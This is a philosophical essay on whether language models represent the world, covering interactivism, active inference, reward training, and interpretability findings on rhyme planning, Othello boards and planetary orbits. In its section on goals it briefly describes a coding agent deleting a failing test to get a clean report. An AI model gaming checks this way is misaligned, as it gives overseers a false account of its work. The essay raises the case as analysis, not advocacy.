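A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes overhead. It has to keep track of what it could do now and choose among the possibilities. According to Bickhard's *Interactivism*, representation begins with a state inside the frog that indicates that a certain flick of the tongue would lead to eating. The indication is true if the situation would support that outcome and false otherwise. Its content is whatever has to hold for the action to go as anticipated, and the frog need not represent those conditions explicitly.

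This gives a new answer to the puzzle of what the frog's state is about. Bickhard distinguishes *contact* from *content*. The frog's visual system responds differently to different surroundings, and usually it is in contact with a fly. But the response doesn't represent a fly, or anything else, until the frog uses it to form an expectation about what it can do. More complex content comes from webs of such expectations. A child who knows a toy block expects that turning it will bring another side into view, that she can come back to it after leaving the room, and that she could do neither if it were burned.

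Bickhard thinks that theories based on correlation or causation leave this out. He compares them to Morse code, in which three dots stand for "s" only for people who already know about dots, letters and the link between them. He says the same of natural correlations. A count of neutrinos in a mine carries information about fusion in the sun, but only physicists who already know about both can use it to learn about the sun. On this view, a researcher can likewise read the name of a capital from a model's activations only by already knowing about both activations and capitals.

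The frog can also find out that it was wrong. If it flicks its tongue and the food it anticipated doesn't arrive, this failure can change what it does next. Bickhard insists that any theory of content must explain such *system-detectable error*, because learning from mistakes would be impossible without it. He argues that selection-based theories can't explain it, since an animal has no access to its evolutionary history and so can't check its states against the content that history gave them. But an animal can notice that something has gone wrong without knowing what its states mean, if it has a mechanism that compares what it expected with what happened. Natural selection could have produced that mechanism.

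A base model meets some of Bickhard's requirements. Its activations respond differently to different texts, and it anticipates what comes next. It also receives evidence of its errors, because the actual next token enters the network at the following position, where later layers could in principle compare it with the model's earlier prediction. During pretraining, however, the next word of a document never depends on anything the model does. The model therefore anticipates only which text follows which, whereas Bickhard requires a system to anticipate what would follow if it acted in a certain way.

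An agent that writes code comes much closer to what Bickhard requires. It changes a function, runs the tests, gets an unexpected error message and tries something else. It anticipated the result of its own action, and it detected the error when the anticipation turned out to be false. Bickhard has no objection to machines as such, since he treats robots as a continuation of the development that led from bacteria to frogs. He would still say that the coding agent lacks a source of norms, because on his account something counts as an anticipation only if it serves a function in a system that helps to maintain itself. These two demands are separate, so someone could accept his account of what anticipations are about but reject his account of where norms come from. They would then have a reason to attribute content to the agent, at least about files and tests.

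### Predictions that keep a body alive

*Active inference*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, makes prediction central to everything an organism does. The organism has a *generative model*, an internal model of how its sensations arise, and tries to keep its sensations close to what the model predicts. The theory measures the mismatch by a quantity called free energy:

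$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\right] - \ln p(o)$$

Here *o* is what the organism senses, *s* is the hidden cause, *q* is the organism's current guess about the cause, and *p* is its generative model. The first term measures how far the guess is from the best guess the model allows given the sensation. The second is the *surprise*, which is large when the sensation is improbable under the model. Perception reduces the first term by improving the guess, and action reduces the second by changing what the organism senses.

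Suppose a mammal's generative model expects a body temperature of 37°C, normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a degree. Leaving out a constant, the surprise at temperature *T* is 2(*T* − 37)², which is 0 at 37°C, 2 at 38°C and 8 at 39°C. The animal can reduce the surprise by sweating or moving into the shade. It could also do so by coming to expect 39°C, but an animal that always adjusted its expectations would soon die. Some predictions therefore have to stay fixed while the body changes to fit them, like the setting on a thermostat. *A tale of two densities* argues on these grounds that the generative model is really a control system, which the organism uses to choose actions that keep it within the normal bounds for its kind.

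The surprise term and the pretraining loss have the same form: the negative logarithm of the probability of what was actually observed. But pretraining can reduce it only by changing the probabilities, because the text is fixed. The model also doesn't need to see any particular text. A model trained entirely on reports of disasters does well if it predicts disasters, while an animal that accurately predicts its own overheating still has to get out of the sun. On this theory, then, a pretrained predictor lacks both the power to change what it will observe and expectations that persist despite contrary evidence.

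In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2024) argue that genuine understanding requires testing a model through action. An organism's model has to predict and control the sensory effects of what the organism does, so every action tests the model. They argue that systems that learn passively miss this testing. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) add that an organism's model includes what is good or bad for the organism, and they write that current generative models "have no intentions."

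None of this strictly requires a biological body. In the same article, Pezzulo and colleagues imagine a digital sports coach with no body that learns from players' results which advice helps. It acts and sees the results, but it has no needs. So one can argue that meaning needs action without arguing that it needs life. The argument for action looks stronger, because a learner that can intervene can distinguish causes from correlations much more easily than one that only watches.

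The most detailed recent statement of the biological view is *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, from July 2026. In it, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) define training as passive when someone other than the learner selects the data. They observe that robot developers usually start with a language model and add other abilities to it, whereas children develop in the opposite order. A child has handled and broken things before she learns the word "fragile", and she has needs even earlier. The brain uses internal signals to estimate bodily states such as hunger, thirst or cold, and anticipates what the body will need. This gives the organism an internal measure of success, whereas a developer has to supply an artificial system's reward from outside.

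Where the reward signal arises may matter less than this argument suggests. Evolution imposed our taste for sweetness on us, and that taste still rewards us for drinking lemonade that does us no good. The signal comes from inside the body, but nobody chose it, and it can work against the body's needs. Calling it the organism's own therefore doesn't explain why it would be a better source of meaning than a reward that an engineer designed.

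One of the paper's examples also shows that an organism's needs may give it little representational content. The roundworm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. Researchers held a worm still, recorded 109 of its neurons, and found that the activity kept cycling through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues regard this as a minimal model, mostly of the worm's own movements and hardly of its surroundings. The worm represents very little of the world, even though its survival is at stake. They also admit that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners might form similar representations of some things, such as space.

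### Whether a language model already acts

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) answer an early version of the argument in "Generating meaning". They accept active inference and argue that language models fit it, in an unusual way. A model's outputs are its actions. People carry out the plans it suggests, other software uses its text, and developers collect some of its writing from websites to train the next model. In 2023, models lacked quick feedback on these actions. An animal sees at once what its movement did, while a new model came out perhaps once a year and learned little about the effects of the last one.

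Kulveit and colleagues also describe a language model's position as odd. It is like that of someone whose only contact with the world is overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A listener who hears "she drew her sword" can't tell whether this is history, fantasy or a video game. They suggest that this is one reason why models invent things, since a predictor with no fixed standpoint has to allow for all these possibilities. The basic mechanism also doesn't mark which words in the input the model wrote itself. Animals have circuits that separate the effects of their own actions from other input. When they move, a copy of the motor command goes to the senses and cancels the sensations expected from the movement.

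Action, in the sense that matters here, requires more than having effects. A forecast of rain may lead people to buy umbrellas, but the forecasting program does not predict rain *in order to* sell them. During pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on the text it is predicting, so training cannot favour predictions for their effects. Kulveit and colleagues are right that this lack of feedback was never inevitable in principle. They expected commercial pressure to supply the feedback, and agents that run code and read the results now largely have it within a single task. What an agent learns during the task is still usually not stored in its weights, though it may be kept in notes.

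*The Problem of Meaning* goes further and proposes a norm that an artificial agent could have for itself. The agent would choose plans with the lowest *expected* free energy, which favours outcomes that its model treats as preferred and observations that will reduce its uncertainty. The paper itself raises the objection that such a program might be only a model of an autonomous agent, just as a model of a storm is not a storm, and that real autonomy might need a material body. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what autonomy is. A program that regulates its own behaviour is autonomous if that is all autonomy requires, but if autonomy means keeping oneself in existence, merely computing how to do so is not enough.

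### Norms without needs

Someone who accepts the selection-based theory can accept nearly all of this view's account of bacteria but deny that it sets a limit for machines. A bacterium's needs explain why evolution favoured bacteria that swim towards sugar. In training, a developer's rewards determine what is favoured. On the selection-based theory, a standard of success that comes from rewards is as good as one that comes from needs.

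The enactivist will answer that the standard in training belongs to the developer, and it did come from the developer. But a police dog that searches for explosives has both a standard of its own and one that came from its handler. Its need for food motivates the search, while its training determines what it searches for. If the handler had trained it with hidden truffles instead, the same appetite would have driven it to search for truffles.

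An appeal to life doesn't solve the frog's problem, because the same problem arises for the bacterium. Suppose a chemist adds a molecule that fits the bacterium's sugar receptor but that the bacterium cannot digest. The bacterium swims towards it as readily as it would towards sugar. We would like to call this a mistake, and the bacterium's need for energy explains why the mistake matters. But that need doesn't determine whether the state represented sugar, food, or a molecule of a certain shape. If it represented a molecule of that shape, the bacterium made no mistake.

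Bickhard can reply that the dog's state gets its content from an anticipation, roughly that sitting down here will bring a treat, and that the explosives are part of what makes the anticipation true. But the handler's presence and the treat in his pocket are also part of what makes it true. If the content includes everything that has to hold for the anticipation to be true, the state is no more about the explosives than about the handler or the treat.

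People also have beliefs that do nothing for their survival. Someone who is dying and no longer cares what happens to her can still know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. An enactivist can reply that she acquired the concept of a capital when things mattered to her, and that her body is still working to keep itself alive. Both points are true, but neither explains what having something at stake now contributes to the content of her belief. The view is more persuasive about understanding, at least in Haugeland's cases. A reader who has never minded losing anything could learn what can be inferred from the word "grief" and still not understand why someone would travel a long way to visit a grave.

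### A rhyme chosen in advance

The representations discussed so far have mostly been descriptive: they are supposed to fit how things are. *Purposive* representations specify how things are to become. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. A purposive representation is like the list, and it is natural to think that only a creature with needs could have one.

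During pretraining, a language model is in the detective's position, because its predictions have to match text that already exists, and any mismatch counts as the model's error. When the model generates text, its choices determine what the text will be. Choosing a single token hardly amounts to having a purpose, since nothing has to happen between the choice and the result. A state that specifies something several words ahead is more interesting, because the system has to arrange the words in between to get there.

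In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit". This suggests that the model did not write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

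They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", although this does not rhyme. In both cases the earlier words in the line also changed so that they led sensibly to the new ending. The feature at the line break therefore helped determine both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it.

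The model could have had a purpose even if, as a sceptic might say, it was only predicting how a poet would finish the couplet. Pretraining would reward this prediction, because guessing the rhyme makes it easier to guess the words before it. But according to active inference, people move their arms in roughly the same way. The brain predicts the sensations of the movement, and reflexes make the prediction come true. A prediction that brings about its own fulfilment by shaping the steps towards it does much of what an intention does.

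Intentions also persist in the face of obstacles. Researchers could force an unexpected word into the middle of the line and see whether the model still ends it with "rabbit", switches to "habit", or fails to rhyme. A model that regularly found another way to end on the same word would have something more like a goal than the original interventions show. The state specifies only a word at the end of a line of verse, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it concerns an animal. But it does specify something for the model to bring about, even though the model had nothing at stake in whether the couplet rhymed. If specifying something to bring about is enough to make a representation purposive, then purposive representations don't require needs.

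### Stable goals and rewards

Making one plan in one couplet is not enough for a system to want something. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They look for such dispositions in language models and find the evidence inconclusive.

They do not think it is a problem that a model can only produce text. A person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires, and a model can do many things with text. In one study that they cite, models played bargaining games in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer. The earlier GPT-3 model made higher offers if it had previously been the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence,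 because they divide a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when the plan fails. It is natural to describe this behavior by saying what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise three objections to this: small changes of wording can make models behave differently, a user's prompt sets an agent's goals, and each session starts afresh. The last two don't seem decisive. Employees pursue goals that someone else has set, and a person who could form no new memories would still want to eat. Many agents also now keep notes from one session to the next. A more serious worry, which they take from Raphaël Millière, is that pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence an agent's behaviour, and that the result may be a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. To settle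 this, researchers would have to vary the wording and the obstacles systematically and find out which goals the agent keeps pursuing.

Training by reward might produce such ends. In its simplest form, the model generates a reply *y*, receives a reward *R*(*y*), and changes its weights in the direction

$$R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that it gave to the reply and ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the logarithm most steeply. Pretraining also raises the logarithm of a probability. But there the text comes from people and the model has no influence on it, whereas here the model writes the text itself and the size of the change depends on what the text achieved. In practice, developers often subtract the average reward first. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at a program and three pass the tests, with a reward of 1 for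 passing and 0 for failing. The average is 0.3, so training pushes up the passing attempts with a weight of 0.7 and pushes down the others with a weight of 0.3.

A state survives pretraining because it helped the model match text that its outputs could not affect, but it may survive reward training because of what it brought about. On a selection-based theory, a purposive representation needs exactly this kind of history, so a state inside a coding agent could have the function of getting the tests to pass. Reward training also gives the agent long practice in acting and seeing the result, which Bickhard and Pezzulo's group say a passive learner lacks. It moves the model towards active inference in another way too, by making some outputs probable because they lead to a preferred result, even if people rarely write them.

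Reward training does not give the model a need. A deployed agent normally receives no reward, and when it fails at a task it loses nothing that it was maintaining. An engineer could change that by requiring an agent to earn the money for its own computing, so that it would stop running if it ran out. The agent would then have something resembling a metabolism, and Bickhard might have to credit it with functions. But it is hard to believe that its state for Canberra would come to be about a city because the agent had started paying for its computing.

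The contents of goals are also no easier to determine than those of beliefs. If a coding agent's reward depends only on passing the tests, training favours whatever gets them to pass. Usually that is a working program, but an agent that can edit the tests may delete one that keeps failing. Whether it has then succeeded depends on whether its goal was a working program or a clean test report. If the tests used in training were sound and the agent could not alter them, pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

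## Whether a model trained on text represents only text

Pretraining rewards a model only for fitting existing text, whereas a coding agent's reward depends on what its program does when it runs. Many people conclude that pretraining alone could not produce a model that represents anything except text. Williams calls models trained this way *text-bound* and treats this as the main challenge for anyone who thinks their states are about the world.

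The argument needs two premises:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting words.
2. A system represents only what its training rewards it for getting right.
3. So a pretrained model represents only words and the patterns they form.

Premise 1 is true of pretraining but not of the later stages. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which people seldom state. The nickname "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, reflects a similar premise.

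Ruyant gives a separate reason, based on tokens. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". You can represent a word by representing its parts, but those parts are not parts of the thing the word stands for. Ruyant concludes that when a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the token represents an English word rather than a kind of astronomical body. But people read English from letters, none of which stands for a part of Venus, and still think about the planet. Ruyant's argument is about the model's inputs and outputs as people use and interpret them, so it doesn't settle what the states in between represent.

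### Reproduction and eyes

Natural selection favours traits only insofar as they lead to more surviving offspring. It produced eyes because animals that can see where they are going tend to live longer and breed more. A hawk's brain represents mice, which helps the hawk reproduce. If premise 2 were true, it could represent only reproduction. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about language models. Training rewards the prediction of words, but an internal model of some physics would be a good means of predicting the words in a physics textbook.

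One difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, while training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant, and they seem to be right, because it affects how quickly a useful mechanism appears and not what makes it useful.

A more serious difference is the one Cojocariu found between frogs and models. Mice took part in the selection of hawks, but during pretraining nothing outside the text reaches the model or corrects it. So the comparison refutes premise 2, but it doesn't show that a text predictor will develop anything like an eye. Selection keeps only useful traits, and fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations have often lost their eyes. Whether a text predictor develops something like an eye likewise depends on how much it has to keep track of to predict the text well.

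### What good prediction demands

Let *h* be the text so far, *p*(*x*|*h*) the true probability that token *x* comes next, and *q*(*x*|*h*) the probability that the model gives it. The model's expected loss after *h* is the average of −log *q*, weighted by how often each token really follows. Writing log *q* as log *p* − log(*p*/*q*) splits the loss into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x\mid h)\log q(x\mid h) = -\sum_x p(x\mid h)\log p(x\mid h) + \sum_x p(x\mid h)\log\frac{p(x\mid h)}{q(x\mid h)}$$

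The first part is the *entropy* of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the *divergence* of the model's distribution *q* from the true distribution *p*, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. The best possible predictor therefore gives every token its true probability.

An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish histories with different futures. If "1" is more likely after one history than after another, the model's outputs must differ. If the two futures differ only ten tokens later, the outputs must differ by then. But if two histories have exactly the same future, distinguishing them does not reduce the loss.

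Imagine a machine with a hidden switch. Someone tosses a coin, sets the switch to A or B, and never touches it again. In position A the machine prints "1" with probability 0.9, and in position B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it prints "0". A predictor receives only the digits. At the start it should give "1" a probability of 0.55, halfway between the two. If a "1" then appears, the probability that the switch is at A rises to

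$$P(A\mid 1) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

and the probability that the next digit is also "1" becomes 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

A predictor that ignored the first digit and stayed at 0.55 would now have an expected loss of 0.643, using natural logarithms. The best predictor's loss is 0.536, which is the entropy. The difference of 0.107 is the divergence, and training can remove it only by making the output depend on evidence about the switch. The predictor can discard the order of the digits without increasing its loss, though, because the probability of A is 0.36 after both "10" and "01", and any continuation has the same probability after either one.

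The mathematics is silent on what the switch *is*. It might select one of two biased coins. The digits might record dry and wet days in one of two climates, or the habits of one of two authors. The best predictions are the same in each case. The predictor doesn't even need to treat A as a thing with an identity, because the odds of A depend only on how many ones and zeros have appeared:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 4.5^{\,n_1}\times 0.125^{\,n_0}$$

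Here *n*₁ is the number of ones and *n*₀ the number of zeros. A state that tracks the probability of A therefore also tracks a weighted count of digits, so a sceptic can say that the state represents only the count.

A state of a text-only model can always be redescribed in terms of the text it was computed from, but this does not show that the state is about text. The visual system computes its states from what reaches the retina, and few people conclude that we only ever see our retinas. The redescription does show that something else is needed to make the hidden cause of the input the content of the state.

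The derivation also concerns only outputs, and a lookup table like Block's could produce the right ones. To find out how a real network produces them, researchers have to look inside it. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which are like the machine with the switch except that the hidden state can change at each step. With two hidden states, an ideal predictor's beliefs about the current state are a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, they are a point inside a triangle. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the transformers' activations contained these points in the predicted arrangement, even when the points formed a complicated fractal.

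The activations also held information about symbols further ahead than the next one. The loss at a single position doesn't require this, but training may still favour it because later positions can use what earlier ones have computed. The experiment shows that a network can come to track a hidden cause just by learning to predict its effects. It can't show much about reference to the outside world, because the hidden states were only states of the process that generated the data.

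### A board recovered from lists of moves

A hidden state is easier to recognise in games. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games, and it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Its predictions suggested that it was keeping track of the pieces, but the researchers did not examine how it might do so.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this for Othello, a simpler game on an eight-by-eight board. When a player places a disc, it captures any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line, and these change colour. A game record lists only the squares where players placed discs. To know who holds a square twenty moves later, you have to work through all the captures.

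Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of sixty tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. They told it nothing about the board or the rules, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on test games, including ones with that opening.

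They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that used only the network's activations to classify each square as empty, black or white. Using activations from the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when they applied it to a network with random weights.

A successful probe shows that the board can be recovered from the network's activations, but not that the network computed it. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the activations might contain little more than the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computed the board from the moves. The probe did much worse on the random network, whose activations also carry information about the moves, which makes this explanation less likely. But even if the network did compute the board, it might not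 use the result.

Interventions can test whether the network uses the information that the probe finds. Li and colleagues changed the network's activations partway through a game until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. It averaged 0.12 errors per position. Without the intervention, the average against the same altered board was 2.68.

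When they repeated this with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell to 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network could not have been recalling what usually follows such positions, because they never occur in a game.

The model represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought. They had also tried *linear* probes, which can only add up the activations with different weights and so can do much less computation of their own. These probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used linear probes to identify whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. These probes got 99.6% of squares right.

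This makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves. It also let Nanda and colleagues change a disc's colour by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They warn that researchers can easily project their own categories onto a network. A person watching the game would naturally think of the discs as black or white, and the first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect those colours.

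The result holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that a test using no labelled examples recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Rules of thumb

Other findings about Othello give less support to the idea that the network has a single, well-organised model of the game. If the network worked out the legal moves from its representation of the board, that representation should appear in earlier layers than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appear first. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Changing the network's representation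 of the board still changes the moves at this stage, which suggests that the network uses it alongside some shortcut. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who suggested that even the step from board to move relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks by training them further on a few examples from invented tasks in which every Othello board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. A network that organised games by their boards should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and should not systematically confuse games that reach different boards. The researchers scored both abilities on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the network is uninformative.

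A transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining did not help with the first ability and made the network worse at the second.

They also trained a network to output the whole board, and found that its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. One would expect this from the derivation, because at any point, distinguishing two boards lowers the loss only if they differ in what may come next. Boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, but a transformer can use the whole list of moves again when that happens.

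These results are compatible with the 1.7% error rate. A probe can find the board in the activations even if the network relies on something else when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different summaries of a game may be readable from the same activations, and that a standard probe can't tell which one the network is using. Interventions are better at showing this, but they test only how the network chooses a move.

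### Planets without gravity

In the best-known part of the same paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planets' orbits also learns the law that explains them. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict a planet's position. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also covered much that Kepler had not dealt with.

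Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs very few measurements to work out the forces in a new solar system, so they gave the transformer only 1% of the forces in ours, and its force predictions were poor.

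They went on to train it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. The true law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same software recovered the true law every time.

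The test is too strict in one respect. Heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, so a planet's own mass makes almost no difference to its orbit. Two planets with different masses can therefore move identically even though the forces on them differ, and a network can predict their motion well without distinguishing them. But this excuses only part of the failure, because mass stays constant along an orbit, and a network that was wrong only about mass would still produce a force that falls off with the square of the distance.

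Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more ordinary cause. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token with a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions began no more related than distant ones. In the trained network, a linear probe for its map of space reached an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map can't reliably work out the distance from the sun or the square of that distance.

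They trained new networks on the plain coordinates, adding some noise so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network encoded the ellipse when it had a long history of positions, and the force when it had only two, which are hardly enough to fit a curve. Liu and colleagues call these a Keplerian and a Newtonian model of the world. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less.

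Their data were simpler than the original data. Every sun had the same mass, and what they called the force depended only on the planet's position. They also relied on probes, which show that the networks encode these quantities but not that the networks use them. Even so, the comparison undermines premise 2. The same goal, predicting the next position, led to two different internal organisations, so the goal can't determine which one a network has. The comparison equally undermines the hope that a good enough predictor must arrive at the underlying laws, because the network that predicted best had less need to encode them.

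A network that fails to find Newton's law may still represent planets and not only numbers. Kepler had no theory of gravity, but his ellipses were still about planets. The orbit study is evidence about how deep a model's account of its subject goes, and even a shallow account can be about planets.

### The board or the moves

Even if a probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's internal state, and editing that state changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board, the state may represent either the board or a pattern in the list of moves. The pattern would be whatever the list shares with other lists that allow the same continuations. Because the moves determine the board, the board and the pattern always match in normal play.

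An intervention can't by itself settle whether a model represents only text. After "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers locate the state that marks "these" as plural and change it to singular, "apple" should become more probable. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers have used such methods to find representations of grammatical number. But grammatical number is a property of words, so a state can pass both tests, carrying the information and controlling the output, and still be about language.

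The best evidence that Othello-GPT represents more than a pattern of moves comes from interventions that change its internal state to represent a board no legal game can reach. Such a state can't be a summary of the moves in any legal game. The network represents the squares as separate entries that can change one at a time, as they can on a board. A sceptic may answer that each entry still summarises some feature of the moves, but that feature is very hard to describe without mentioning squares and captures.

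Even if the state represents the board, it isn't obvious that it represents anything in the world. A computer generated the 20 million games at random, without anyone placing discs on a physical board. The board is an abstract structure that the rules define, and Goldstein and Levinstein compare those rules to a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The Othello experiments show that prediction can lead a network to reconstruct the hidden formal structure behind a sequence, but not that it can lead a network to represent physical things such as cities and rivers.

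*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* claims that pretrained states represent statistics about which words occur together. If this means simple facts, such as how often one move follows another, Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a counterexample, since such facts aren't enough to determine who holds a square after a series of captures. If it means anything that can be computed from the text, the board is also a statistic, and the claim rules out little. This doesn't affect the paper's argument from selection, because no probe can confirm or refute a theory of what gives states their content.

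Coelho Mollo and Millière base their tentative case for pretrained models on results like these. Ordinary writing follows looser rules than a board game, but models trained on it still encode information about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, which had learned about both from text. This information also has gaps. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a 2024 study by Vafa and others that found negative results about the city maps inside models trained on navigation.

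In ordinary text, unlike in Othello, what people write can differ from the facts, as with Australia's capital. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw", which correctly predicts what people write but is now wrong about Poland. The move doesn't change the model's weights, so no probe or intervention could show whether its answer should be judged against what people write or against the facts about Poland.

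## Whether meaning needs senses and a body

Most people who use the word "Warsaw" have never been there, but unlike a text-only model, nearly all of them have walked down a street and heard traffic. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) quotes three philosophers who thought that a mind without senses could not think: Aristotle held that the soul "never thinks without an image", Aquinas that everything in the intellect was first in the senses, and Hume that simple ideas come from simple impressions. Hume allowed one exception, that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. His exception raises the question of how large a gap in experience a mind can fill.

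### Concepts made of perceptions

The best-known modern version of Hume's view is the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbols. In such theories, a concept consists of traces of perception and action, which the brain partly re-runs when we think. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of the concept "football", which would draw on the movements of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of someone striking the ball.

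The brain seems to reuse its systems for navigation when it thinks about other things. Pezzulo and colleagues describe rats that learned to press a lever to start a tone that changed in pitch, then release the lever when the tone reached a target pitch. Neurons of the kind that fire at particular places in a room also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were. When they later drew conclusions about the characters, a brain region involved in navigation showed a pattern of activity like the one it shows for physical space.

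These experiments are about how people and rats think, and another kind of thinker might do it differently. For example, children learn to count on their fingers, but a calculator does arithmetic without them. Pezzulo and colleagues also report that some of the navigation activity appears before an animal has explored anything, so not all of it comes from experience.

Psychologists disagree about how much of a concept is sensory. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, describe a range of views from "unembodied", on which concepts need no grounding in the senses, to "strong embodiment", on which they are completely grounded. The claim that a system without senses can't have states about anything is different from the claim that it can't have the *same* concepts as people. A woman born without a sense of smell lacks part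 of what others have in their concept of a rose, but she still thinks about roses. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, allows for this difference when he writes that if humanlike understanding depends on a body, most language models can't understand language, "at least in the same way that humans do". Barsalou's theory, if true of people, supports the second claim, but the first needs a separate argument, such as Harnad's.

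### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad proposed to solve his Chinese dictionary puzzle by connecting some symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. *Iconic* representations preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, which lets us tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that reliably mark something as a horse. Once such categories have names, the names can be combined to describe new categories. If you can recognise horses and stripes, and someone tells you that a zebra is a horse with stripes, you can pick out the first zebra you meet.

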